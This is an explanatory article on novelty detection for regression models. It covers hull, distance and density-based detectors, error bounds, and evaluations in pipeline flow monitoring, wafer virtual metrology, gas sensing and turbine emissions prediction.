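# Novelty detection for regression models, and whether flagging unfamiliar inputs makes their predictions more trustworthy

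## Novel inputs, extrapolation and wrong predictions are three different things

A regression model predicts one or more numbers from an input, such as a flow rate from sensor readings, a melting point from a description of a molecule, or a steering angle from the pixels of a photograph. Engineers fit the model to training data, a collection of inputs whose correct outputs they already know, and then apply it to inputs whose outputs they don't know. The fitted model is in effect a long formula that returns a number for any input in the right format. A house-price model fitted to flats in one city will also return a price for a lighthouse, and nothing about that price will show that the input was unlike the training data.

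Novelty detection is a way to catch such cases by deciding, from the training inputs alone, whether a new input is unlike them. Most detectors compute a novelty score, which rises as an input becomes less like the training inputs, and flag the input when its score exceeds a threshold. Many users set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of ordinary inputs, so about one ordinary input in a hundred is flagged. The system usually responds to a flag with rejection, which means withholding the prediction and turning to a fallback, such as a person, a physics model or a safe manoeuvre.

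*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems that may decline to predict, and traces the idea back to 1970. It lists several sources of novel inputs: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift over the years, and occasionally someone constructs an input to mislead the model.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Novelty detection is one way to look for such inputs, but it is imperfect because a rare input from the training distribution can look novel, and an input from a different distribution can closely resemble typical training data. Chemists use the term "applicability domain" for the region of inputs where they consider a model's predictions reliable. Unlike a novelty score, an applicability domain therefore implies something about the model's errors.

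### What "trustworthy" means for a predicted number

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its widely used AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's third section, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. The relevant one here is "valid and reliable", which NIST considers necessary for trustworthiness and draws as the base under the others. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions".

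A test on held-out data is evidence of a model's accuracy only under the test's conditions. Novelty detection is appealing because it attempts to flag when those conditions have changed. NIST notes that managing risk may require human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, and rejecting a prediction is one way to prompt that intervention.

A numerical prediction is wrong, or unreliable, if its error exceeds what the application allows. An error of two degrees may be harmless in a weather forecast but ruinous in a fermentation tank. Hendrickx and colleagues define an ideal rejector as one that rejects exactly those inputs on which the model's error exceeds the tolerance. Nobody can compute this rejector, because that would require knowing the true values. A novelty detector is a substitute, and its usefulness depends on how closely the inputs it flags match those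 the ideal rejector would reject.

### Ranges, hulls and the trouble with many dimensions

Extrapolation means predicting outside the region that the training inputs enclose. The simplest definition treats this region as a box, so the model extrapolates if any input variable falls below its lowest or above its highest training value. A stricter definition uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The hull fits inside the box, but a point in the box can still lie outside the hull.

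Finding the faces of a hull in many dimensions is computationally infeasible, but checking whether a single point lies inside is easy. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) do this with a linear program that searches for suitable weights. If they exist, the point is inside. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the use of the hull as a boundary for trusting a neural network to Courrieu in 1994.

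Sometimes the training inputs all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, two pressure gauges on one pipe may have agreed in every training record, so all the data lie on a line in the plane of the two readings. If one gauge fails, the new point falls off that line. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this case hyperpolation and reserves "extrapolation" for points that are outside the hull but still in the flat subspace that the data span.

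The hull is no longer useful for distinguishing between new points when there are many input variables. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that above roughly 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any data set of realistic size. A point is outside the hull if it lies further along some direction than every training point. There are so many more directions in 100 dimensions than in a plane that nearly every new point is the most extreme along at least one of them. Volume is also concentrated near the surface in high dimensions. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes in an appendix that, in high dimension, a model must extrapolate even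 to predict new points from the training distribution.

Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem by Bárány and Füredi that quantifies this. For N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends, as d grows, to one if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to zero if N falls short of it. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points, though this figure indicates only a scale because the theorem concerns the limit of large d. Balestriero and colleagues also measured the effect on real images, using random selections from the 512 numbers that a standard neural network produced for each image. For CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, 92% of test images lay inside the training hull with 10 numbers, 21% with 20, and none with 30.

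Extrapolation can remain common even when data vary in only a few underlying ways, as real data tend to. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with an artificial data set that follows a single bent curve through space. How often extrapolation occurs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data, and a curve that keeps turning can span many dimensions.

They concluded that lying outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, since networks do well on test images that are nearly all outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed that nearly all test images lie outside. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a bottleneck and reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's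 accuracy, and in that small space nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. With a 16-number bottleneck about half of them did, so he could compare images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, but whether the image lay inside the hull was not a dependable predictor.

The two sides disagree about whether networks "really" extrapolate, but they agree that hull membership is a poor guide to error. Their evidence comes from image classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong, so it applies to regression only by analogy. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. A point's distance from the hull may matter even where simply being outside it does not. The hull is still of some use for models with few input variables,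 and materials researchers have tested it on such models. Barbiero and colleagues point out that it is of no use when there are more input variables than training examples, because the hull then has no volume.

### Two small examples in which the detectors disagree

If two inputs, such as a person's height and arm span, are each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, nearly all training points lie close to the diagonal. The point (1.5, −1.5), a tall person with short arms, would pass a typical range check on each input because each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, but the combination is extremely unusual.

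Mahalanobis distance brings this out. It measures how far a point lies from the mean of the training inputs, in units of how much the data vary in that direction. For two standardised inputs a and b with correlation r, its square is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

For (1.5, −1.5), the tall person with short arms, this gives a D² of 8.55/0.19 = 45. For (1.5, 1.5), the tall person with long arms, it gives 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, even though both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean. If the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, 99% of points have a D² below 9.2, so a limit set there would flag only the person with short arms.

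The second example shows a weakness of Mahalanobis distance. The training inputs are spread evenly over a ring around the origin, between radius 4 and radius 5, as the positions of a machine part moving in a circle might be. The two points to compare are the empty centre of the ring and a point just beyond its outer edge, at radius 5.2 on the diagonal.

| Check | Centre of the ring | Point at radius 5.2 |
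|---|---|---|
| Range of each input (−5 to 5) | inside | inside |
| Convex hull | inside | outside |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 2.6 |
| Distance to nearest training input | 4 | about 0.2 |

The centre is the mean of the data, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the lowest possible novelty score, even though no training input lies within four units of it. The Gaussian cutoff of 9.2 flags neither point. A cutoff at the 99th percentile of the training scores, about 2.4, is worse because it flags the point beside the data and passes the centre. The convex hull test makes the same mistake. Nearest-neighbour distance and kernel density estimation, which scores an input by the density of training inputs around it, both correctly rank the centre as more novel.

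Whether an input counts as novel therefore depends on the detector. Mahalanobis distance suits data that form one roughly elliptical cloud, but it fails on data with holes, bends or several clusters. Nearest-neighbour distance handles odd shapes but needs a sensible scale for each input variable. In its plain form, it would score the two people in the first example by ordinary distance, which doesn't directly account for the correlation.

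### What makes a prediction wrong

None of these scores has so far involved an error. To see how novelty and error relate, write the output as y = f(x) + e, where f is the true function and e is noise, the part of the output that the input does not determine. The noise averages zero and has variance σ²(x), which may differ from one input to another. Let g be the fitted model. The expected squared error at a new input x is then

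E[(y − g(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − g(x))².

This follows from writing y − g(x) as e + (f(x) − g(x)) and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because the noise does. If the noise at some input has a standard deviation of 3 and the model's prediction differs from f(x) by 4, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, and the root-mean-square error is 5.

An input-only novelty score misses much of this because it does not depend on the outputs. If all the training outputs were replaced and the inputs kept the same, the model's errors would change, but the novelty score of every new input would not. Three sources of error can therefore grow without changing the score.

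One cause of wrong predictions is noise. If two patients have identical test results but one recovers in 3 days and the other in 30, no model can be right about both, however many similar patients are in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call refusing to predict for this reason ambiguity rejection, as opposed to novelty rejection.

A prediction can also be wrong because the model fits poorly in a region full of data. *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (Climaco and Garcke, 2023) uses an example in which the true function is the product of two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the model is linear. If the data cover the square evenly, symmetry makes the best linear fit zero everywhere. At (0.8, 0.8) the true value is 0.64 but the prediction is about 0, and adding a million more evenly spread training points would not reduce the error. Hendrickx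 and colleagues also classify this as ambiguity, because the model cannot represent the true relation even where it has plenty of data.

The remaining source of wrong predictions is a change in the relation between input and output after training. A model that predicts rents from floor area and district will fail in a year when rents double, even if the flats on the market are no more unusual than before. Anyone who relies on a novelty detector alone is assuming that no such change occurs. Statisticians call this the covariate-shift assumption, under which the distribution of inputs may change but the expected output for a given input stays fixed.

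Hendrickx and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering system design. A rejector that works separately from the predictor can be placed in front of any existing model, avoids running the model on rejected inputs, and makes it clear why a prediction is missing. But it uses only the input, so engineers typically use it only to detect novelty. Rejecting ambiguous cases requires a rejector with access to the predictor. Some researchers go further and argue that monitors should target errors directly.

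### Why distance from the data can still limit the error

The case for novelty detection rests on the gap f(x) − g(x), and on an assumption about how fast the true function can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value never changes by more than L for each unit of distance between inputs. Suppose this holds for both the true function and the model. Take a new input x and its nearest training input t, at distance d. Going from x to t, the true function can have changed by at most Ld. At t itself the model has some error, which training usually keeps small. Going back from t to x, the model can have changed by at most another Ld. Adding the three steps gives

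|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 2Ld + (error at t).

With L = 3 and an error of 0.5 at the training point, the gap is at most 1.1 at a distance of 0.1 but could be as large as 12.5 at a distance of 2. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) give this bound in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, with a limit on the noise as the last term. They call the bound trivial and build a special network to get a tighter one. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023), on learning to control machines from recorded data, proves a variant with a single constant, the rate at which the error itself can change.

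Climaco and Garcke's version bounds expected error by adding a term that grows with distance, a term for label noise, and a term for the worst error on the training set. A novelty score can provide information about only the distance term.

Such a bound requires a value for L, which cannot be determined from data. The steepest slope between any two noise-free training points gives only a minimum for L, because the function may be steeper where there are no data, which is where the bound is needed. The bound is also loose. *DNNR* (2022), a paper on nearest-neighbour regression, compared bounds of this family with actual errors on 2,000 test points. The bounds held, but they exceeded the true errors by about a factor of ten. The errors tended to be smaller where the bounds were smaller, so the bounds had some value for ranking inputs even though they were far too high.

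A bound on the worst-case error also need not track the typical error. Climaco and Garcke studied spreading out the training points to reduce the largest distance from any point in the pool to its nearest training point. In experiments with two regression models on three data sets, this substantially reduced the maximum error compared with other selection methods, but it did not reliably reduce the average error compared with random selection. This suggests that novelty flags are likely to help more with rare, large errors than with everyday inaccuracy.

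Without an assumption like the Lipschitz bound, predictions can be arbitrarily wrong outside the region where training inputs occur, because countless functions agree on all the data but differ elsewhere. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) makes this point, then assumes that the function's slopes (or higher derivatives) in each direction stay within the same limits outside this region as inside it. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the true function, which coincide where there are data and can differ elsewhere.

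They also explain why plain distance can mislead. If the output depends only on the first of two inputs, a new point may lie far from all the data along the second input and still be predictable. Their alternative score is the width between the two bounds divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At a score of 1, the uncertainty from extrapolating is as large as the noise, and above that they advise caution with any single predicted value. The score's advantage comes from using the training outputs to determine which inputs matter, which also means it is no longer novelty detection in the strict sense.

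Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees about extrapolation. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for a class of very smooth functions with infinitely many inputs, a method can extrapolate stably and still improve at a good rate as it becomes more detailed, though possibly more slowly than within the training distribution. The guarantee covers only points within a certain distance of the data, and it depends on how quickly the influence of successive inputs fades, which practitioners rarely know.

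### Novel or familiar, accurate or wrong

Since novelty and error can come apart in either direction, a prediction can fall into any of four cells.

| | Accurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Chicago station, 15 August 2016: predicted 20.3, counted 20.6 | Linear model of a product, at (0.8, 0.8): predicted about 0, truth 0.64 |
| **Novel input** | Straight-line model of a truly linear relation, applied well beyond its data | Chicago station, 1 June 2020: predicted 20.1, counted 0.002 |

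The Chicago figures are daily passengers entering one railway station, in thousands. They come from *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a chapter of the online textbook *Tidy Modeling with R*. The chapter uses a linear regression to predict ridership from the date and earlier ridership at 20 stations, fitted to data from 2001 to August 2016. The model's root-mean-square error was 0.865 on the two weeks after that period and 17.2 on two weeks in June 2020, during the pandemic.

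The model's 95% prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, were about as wide for June 2020 as for August 2016, and the true count lay outside the interval on each of the six days that the chapter prints. A simple novelty score did distinguish the two months. It measured each day's distance from the centre of the training data, after combining the 20 correlated station counts into nine components. The printed days of August 2016 fell between the 55th and 72nd percentiles of the training distances, and those of June 2020 fell beyond the 99th.

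In the table, a flag in the lower-left cell is a false alarm and means losing a good prediction. The upper-right cell contains the errors that no novelty detector will catch. The number of predictions in each cell depends on the application. The boundary between the columns depends on the tolerance, so a user who needs only a rough figure has fewer wrong predictions but, with the same detector, more false alarms.

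### How to test a detector

Researchers use three main measures, and a made-up example with ten predictions shows how they differ. The absolute errors, ordered from the most novel input to the least, are 6.0, 0.9, 5.0, 1.1, 2.0, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0, 0.7 and 1.3, with a mean of 2.3.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. If the tolerance is 3, the predictions with errors of 6.0, 5.0 and 4.0 count as wrong and the other seven as acceptable. Pairing each wrong prediction with each acceptable one gives 21 pairs. The wrong prediction has the more novel input in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/21, or about 0.71.

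A novelty detector's AUROC depends on which inputs count as positive. Many evaluations count inputs from a foreign data set as positive, without checking the predictions. If the model predicts equally well on familiar and foreign inputs, a detector could reach an AUROC of 1 on that test but 0.5 on a test for wrong predictions, which is the only one of the two relevant to reliability.

Rank correlation with error doesn't require an error tolerance. It compares how the inputs rank by novelty with how they rank by size of error, and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). In the example it is 0.35, which looks much weaker than the AUROC of 0.71, although both are computed from the same ten predictions. Rank correlation gives the order of the small errors, which is largely noise, as much weight as whether the large errors come first. Even a score equal to the expected error at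 every input would fall short of 1, because each observed error includes random noise.

The measure closest to practical use is the error among accepted predictions as a function of the share rejected. In the example, rejecting the three most novel of the ten inputs lowers the mean error from 2.3 to 1.6. Rejecting three at random would leave it at 2.3 on average, while an ideal rejector that removed the three largest errors would lower it to 1.1. Both comparisons are needed to tell whether the novelty score helped and how far it fell short of the best possible result.

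Any report of success should also state the share of cases rejected. *Tidy Modeling with R* calls the share of usable results the reportable rate, and warns against a system that performs perfectly but releases predictions for only 2% of cases. In one of its simulations, on a classification task, withholding the least certain results raised accuracy by a few percentage points but made nearly 10% of the predictions unusable. Whether that is a good trade depends on how burdensome the fallback is.

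## Pipelines, wafers and turbines: measurements inferred by a model

Factories and energy companies often need to know quantities that are slow, expensive or impractical to measure directly. They can instead measure something easier and use a regression model to infer the quantity they need. Nobody routinely compares the model's output with the true value, so an error can go unnoticed for a long time. In the early 1990s, this problem led Christopher Bishop to study novelty detection for a neural network that monitored oil pipelines.

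### What flows through the pipe

Offshore wells produce a mixture of oil, water and gas. Separating them on the platform is expensive, so operators may send the mixture along a single pipeline. They still need to know how much oil it contains, to manage the reservoir and to settle accounts when the oil changes ownership, as Bishop explains in *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995).

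Gamma densitometry can examine the mixture without opening the pipe. A beam of gamma rays crosses the pipe, and a detector on the far side records how much gets through. If the beam crosses lengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ of oil, water and gas, its intensity falls from I₀ to I according to

ln(I₀/I) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃,

where each a expresses how strongly that substance absorbs gamma rays of the beam's energy. Measuring at two energies gives two such equations. The three lengths must also add up to the distance across the pipe, which gives a third equation, so an engineer can solve for all three lengths.

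These lengths don't determine how much of the whole pipe each substance fills, because that also depends on how the substances are arranged. Suppose a vertical beam through the centre of a round pipe crosses equal lengths of liquid and gas. If the liquid lies at the bottom, it fills half the pipe. But if it coats the wall around a central core of gas, the core has half the pipe's diameter and so a quarter of its cross-section, and the liquid fills the other three quarters.

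More beams help to tell the arrangements apart. Bishop and James (1993), in *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, trained networks on readings from several beams to infer both the arrangement and the fractions of oil, water and gas, and reported high accuracy for both. They also avoided having to model the physics of the flow, which is difficult because so many arrangements can occur.

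The same variety makes novel inputs likely. A network trained only on layered flow has no basis for predicting the fractions in a pipe with a gas core. A novelty detector can flag such a pipe only if the sensor readings differ from those in training. If the vertical beam were the network's only input, they wouldn't, because the reading would match that of a half-full layered pipe. Adding a horizontal beam through the centre would let the detector flag it. In layered flow that beam crosses only liquid or only gas, so a reading of half liquid on both beams would be new.

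Bishop addressed the general problem in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1993), a conference paper followed by a journal article of the same title in 1994. He argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks partly because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error and investigated how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output. He proposed a way to quantify novelty and demonstrated it on the pipeline problem.

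### Why sparse data leave a model unconstrained

There is a mathematical reason to expect novelty and reliability to be related. Engineers usually fit a regression model by least squares, which means choosing the model that minimises the average squared error on the training data. Let p(x) be the density of the training inputs, which is high where they crowd together and low where they are rare. With the true function f, model g and noise variance σ²(x) from the error formula above, the average squared error approaches

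∫ [σ²(x) + (f(x) − g(x))²] p(x) dx

as the training set grows. The choice of model doesn't affect the noise term, so fitting amounts to shrinking the squared gap between f and g, weighted by p(x). A small gap is costly where the density is high. Where the density is close to zero, the gap can be huge and barely affect the fit.

Suppose 990 training points come from a pipeline's normal operation and 10 from start-up. Reducing the mean squared gap in normal operation by 0.1 lowers the total squared gap by 99. To lower the total by the same amount using the start-up data, the mean squared gap there would have to fall by 9.9. A model too simple to fit both will therefore be less accurate at start-up. A more flexible model may fit both, but the data still don't constrain its predictions where there are no training points.

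In *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz, Bishop and a colleague (1995) made the connection more precise. Bayesian regression starts with a wide range of plausible values for a model's weights and narrows it as data arrive. The remaining range determines the error bar on each prediction. For models that are linear in their weights, they derived an upper bound on the error bars, which shows that they shrink substantially near training points. They also showed that, where data are dense, the part of the variance that comes from uncertain weights can be roughly inversely proportional to the density.

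A simple model of this type illustrates both results. It divides the input range into bins and estimates one constant for each. If each constant has a variance of 100 before any data arrive, and the noise has a variance of 1, n training points in its bin reduce the constant's variance to 1/(0.01 + n).

| Training points in the bin | Variance from the uncertain constant | Expected squared error, with noise |
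|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

A bin with 10 points has an expected squared error only 9% higher than one with 100, although its density is ten times lower. An empty bin has about 50 times the expected squared error of a bin with a single point. Density is therefore much more useful for identifying nearly empty regions than for ranking ordinary inputs, and this favours a low density threshold that flags few inputs. The calculation assumes that the true function is constant within each bin, so it excludes error from a poor choice of model.

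### Turning density into a flag

Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so a detector must estimate it. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every training input and averaging the bumps. For N training inputs x₁ to x_N in d dimensions, and bumps of width h, the estimate at a new input x is

p̂(x) = (1/N) Σₙ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xₙ‖² / 2h²).

The novelty score is −ln p̂(x), which rises as the density falls.

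Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and h is 1. A new input at 2.5 has an estimated density of 0.24 and a novelty score of 1.4, while an input at 7 has a density of 0.0011 and a score of 6.8. To set the threshold, one can compute the density at each training input from the other three, which gives 0.10 at the two ends and 0.18 in the middle. A rule that flags anything below 0.10 would accept the input at 2.5 and flag the one at 7. If the calculation included each input's own bump, training inputs would look more familiar than fresh inputs from the same source, and the detector might flag too many ordinary cases.

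The result depends heavily on h. If h is 0.1, the estimated density at 2.5 is more than 100,000 times lower than at the training inputs on either side, so the detector would treat a point in the middle of the data as extremely novel. If h is 3, the density at 7 is only 2.7 times lower than at 2.5, and the detector hardly distinguishes them. A common remedy is to choose the h that gives the highest density to inputs left out of the estimate. This improves the density estimate, but the choice doesn't depend on where the regression model makes errors.

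### Wafers that nobody measures

Semiconductor manufacturing offers a direct test of whether novelty predicts error. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps to become chips. Manufacturers process wafers in lots of 25 and typically measure only one or two per lot, because measuring takes time and adds nothing to the product. They assume the rest of the lot is similar. Virtual metrology replaces that assumption with a regression model that predicts every wafer's measurements from the processing machine's sensor readings.

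Kang, Kim and Cho (2014), in *Evaluating the reliability level of virtual metrology results for flexible process control*, distinguish two risks in relying on such predictions: "model risk", that the model is inaccurate, and "data risk", that new wafers differ from the ones used to build it. They propose novelty detection to reduce data risk. Their data came from 117 sensors on two photolithography machines at a South Korean manufacturer and from actual measurements of the wafers.

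Engineers had serviced the machines seven times, which split the data into eight periods. In each period, Kang and colleagues trained the models and detectors on the first 100 wafers and tested them on the remaining 36 to 718. Because they retrained both after each service, the results don't show whether a detector would have detected the changes that servicing caused.

They used linear regression, nearest-neighbour regression and a small neural network to predict the measurements, and compared five novelty detectors. The simplest fits one Gaussian distribution to the training wafers and ranks new wafers in the same order as Mahalanobis distance would. Another fits a mixture of Gaussians. K-means clustering scores a wafer by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. Support vector data description transforms the inputs, then encloses most of the training wafers in the smallest possible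 sphere.

Their nearest-neighbour detector combines distance with a local version of the convex hull. It multiplies the average distance to a wafer's nearest neighbours by

2 / (1 + exp(−c)),

where c is the wafer's distance from the hull of those neighbours. The factor is 1 for a wafer inside the hull and approaches 2 far outside it. A wafer with an average distance of 1.5 therefore scores 1.5 if its neighbours surround it, but 2.6 if it lies two units outside their hull. This avoids the problem that the ring example showed for a hull around the whole data set.

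The reliability score in this study has only two levels, low for wafers whose novelty score exceeds a cutoff set at the top 5% of training scores and high for all others. Kang and colleagues also tested a majority vote of the five detectors.

The table below shows their results for linear regression with sensors chosen by stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time. Errors are percentages of the plant's tolerance, 0.003. The share of wafers flagged is an average over all three regression models and both methods of choosing sensors.

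| Detector | Flagged, machine 1 / machine 2 | Mean error, accepted | Mean error, flagged | Within tolerance, accepted | Within tolerance, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 5.9% / 4.3% | 42% | 108% | 93% | 71% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 7.1% / 6.2% | 42% | 74% | 94% | 79% |
| K-means | 2.8% / 2.1% | 43% | 89% | 93% | 76% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.5% / 4.8% | 42% | 79% | 94% | 75% |
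| Support vector data description | 14.8% / 12.5% | 42% | 63% | 94% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 4.3% / 3.1% | 43% | 90% | 93% | 73% |

With every detector, flagged wafers had larger errors on average than accepted ones. For the single Gaussian, the mean error was about two and a half times as large, but the median was only about 50% higher, so a few extreme cases account for much of the difference in means. This fits the earlier suggestion that novelty flags help mainly with rare, large errors.

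The last two columns are less encouraging. Of the wafers that the single Gaussian flagged, 71% had predictions within tolerance, so most flags were false alarms. The figures imply that if it flagged 50 wafers in 1,000, about 15 of those and about 64 of the 950 accepted wafers would have errors beyond the tolerance. The flags would catch roughly a fifth of the unreliable predictions, about four times as many as flagging 50 wafers at random, but setting the flagged predictions aside would lower the share of unreliable predictions in use only from 7.8% to 6.7%. These figures are rough because Kang and colleagues averaged over test cases of different sizes.

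Support vector data description flagged more than twice as many wafers as expected from the 5% cutoff. Kang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the detector drew its boundary too tightly around the 100 training wafers. Many of the extra wafers were ordinary, which explains why its flagged group had the smallest mean error. The researchers advise against the method unless a plant wants very strict monitoring and can tolerate many alarms.

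How much a flag helps also depends on the regression model. With linear regression and the single Gaussian, flagged wafers had a mean error of 108% of the tolerance. With nearest-neighbour regression, this fell to 77%, while the mean error of accepted wafers barely changed. Nearest-neighbour regression probably did better on flagged wafers because it combines the outputs of known wafers, so its predictions cannot stray far outside the values seen in training, as a linear model's can. Novelty flags may therefore be most valuable for models that can extrapolate to extreme values.

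Kang and colleagues tuned their system using prediction errors, which complicates the results. Besides stepwise selection, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters sets of sensors and keeps those that give the largest difference in mean error between flagged and accepted wafers. They used the same criterion to choose the settings of the models and detectors, including under stepwise selection. This tuning used only training wafers, so the test remains fair, but the detectors drew indirectly on the outputs, and a detector built from inputs alone might do worse.

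Choosing a system by this criterion can also favor a less accurate model, because the difference grows when predictions for flagged wafers get worse. For linear regression with the single Gaussian, the genetic algorithm produced a larger difference than stepwise selection, but the mean error rose from 42% to 45% of the tolerance for accepted wafers and from 108% to 128% for flagged ones.

The flagged groups were often tiny: a 5% flag rate in a test set of 36 wafers means about two wafers, so chance could easily reverse the comparison in a single case. Kang and colleagues counted how often accepted wafers had a smaller mean error than flagged ones across combinations of machine, period and measured quantity. With the majority vote, they did in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the regression model and the method of choosing sensors. The individual detectors were less consistent, and two of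 them did no better than an even split in one of the nearest-neighbour regression set-ups.

Kang and colleagues suggest a simple way to use the flags. When the reliability is high, engineers adjust the machine only if the predicted value is outside its control limits. When the reliability is low, they measure the wafer before deciding. A false alarm then adds only one measurement, which engineers can also use to update the detector, so a flag rate of 5% may be worthwhile even if most flags are false alarms. Kang and colleagues hadn't yet tried the procedure in a working control system.

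### A gas sensor tested on unusual air

The evidence is weaker where researchers test only whether a detector recognises unusual conditions. Goodarzi, Arendes and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, estimated the concentration of acetone in indoor air with a low-cost sensor. The sensor has four layers whose electrical resistance changes over time in response to the gases present. The team trained ten neural networks for each layer, 40 in total. On ordinary test data, the combined model had a root-mean-square error below 12 parts per billion.

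To detect unusual conditions, they treated the networks' 40 predictions for each sample as a vector and measured its distance from its five nearest neighbours. Unlike input-only novelty detection, this method uses the networks' outputs. The idea is that the networks tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the same data constrained all of them, and to disagree elsewhere.

The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.93 in separating ordinary samples from those with unusually high gas concentrations. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unusual samples, it also flagged 20% of the ordinary ones. Data collected in later weeks were meant to represent drift, the gradual change in a sensor's response as it ages. The detector separated the original data from the sixth week's data with an AUROC of 0.95, and from the tenth week's with an AUROC of 0.99.

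Goodarzi and colleagues didn't report the errors in the acetone predictions for the unusual or later samples, so these results don't establish that the flagged predictions were worse. They may not have been, because a sample counted as unusual if any of the volatile compounds exceeded its normal range, even if acetone didn't. High ethanol might ruin the acetone estimate or hardly affect it, but flagging the sample would count as a correct detection either way.

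### Turbines without emissions measurements

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), but continuous monitoring equipment is expensive, so operators may use a model to predict emissions from temperatures, pressures and speeds. There may then be no measurements to check the predictions against. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) had operating data from 57 turbines but emissions measurements from only one. They wanted to predict emissions for the other 56 and indicate which predictions to trust.

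Their model is an ensemble of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence of readings one step at a time. Each network uses 64 time steps to predict the next NOx value, with its uncertainty, and the next reading of each sensor. Potts and colleagues first trained the networks on the unlabelled data to predict sensor readings, then on emissions from the one labelled turbine.

The networks are also trained to output a confidence value that estimates their accuracy. The training target for this value is exp(−e/5), where e is the observed absolute error in emissions units. An error of 1 gives a target of 0.82, and an error of 5 gives 0.37.

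The trust score combines four quantities:

- the Mahalanobis distance of the input from the labelled training data, computed from the network's internal representation;
- the total uncertainty of the prediction;
- the disagreement among the networks in the ensemble;
- the learned confidence.

A second model, made of decision trees and trained on labelled validation data, predicts the size of the emissions error from these four numbers. Potts and colleagues convert the predicted error into a score from 0 to 100 and divide the scores into high, medium and low trust. For each prediction, the operator also receives a short explanation and the number of sensors reading outside their training range. Novelty is only one part of this system, and the labelled errors determine how much it affects the score.

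On the labelled turbine, predictions with higher confidence had lower errors on average. The mean absolute error was 0.202 over all predictions, on the study's scale. It fell to 0.170 after removing the least confident 10%, to 0.117 after removing half, and to 0.070 for the most confident 10%. The least confident 10% therefore had a mean error of about 0.50, roughly three times that of the rest. These results are good evidence that the confidence value can rank that turbine's predictions by error, but they don't test the Mahalanobis distance or the trust score.

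The evidence for the trust levels is much thinner:

| Trust level | Labelled predictions | Mean error | Predictions for unlabelled turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 |

Errors rose as trust fell, but only 72 labelled predictions, about 1% of the total, received medium or low trust, compared with 55% of predictions on the unlabelled turbines. Most of the medium and low ratings therefore apply to conditions for which very few prediction errors are known.

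The other turbines appear to operate differently. Their sensor readings vary 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as those of the labelled turbine. The Mahalanobis distance seems to miss part of this difference. Prediction intervals were nearly four times as wide for unlabelled inputs within the distance threshold as for labelled inputs beyond it. One possible reason is that the networks also receive a learned code for each turbine, and only one of the 57 codes was paired with measured emissions.

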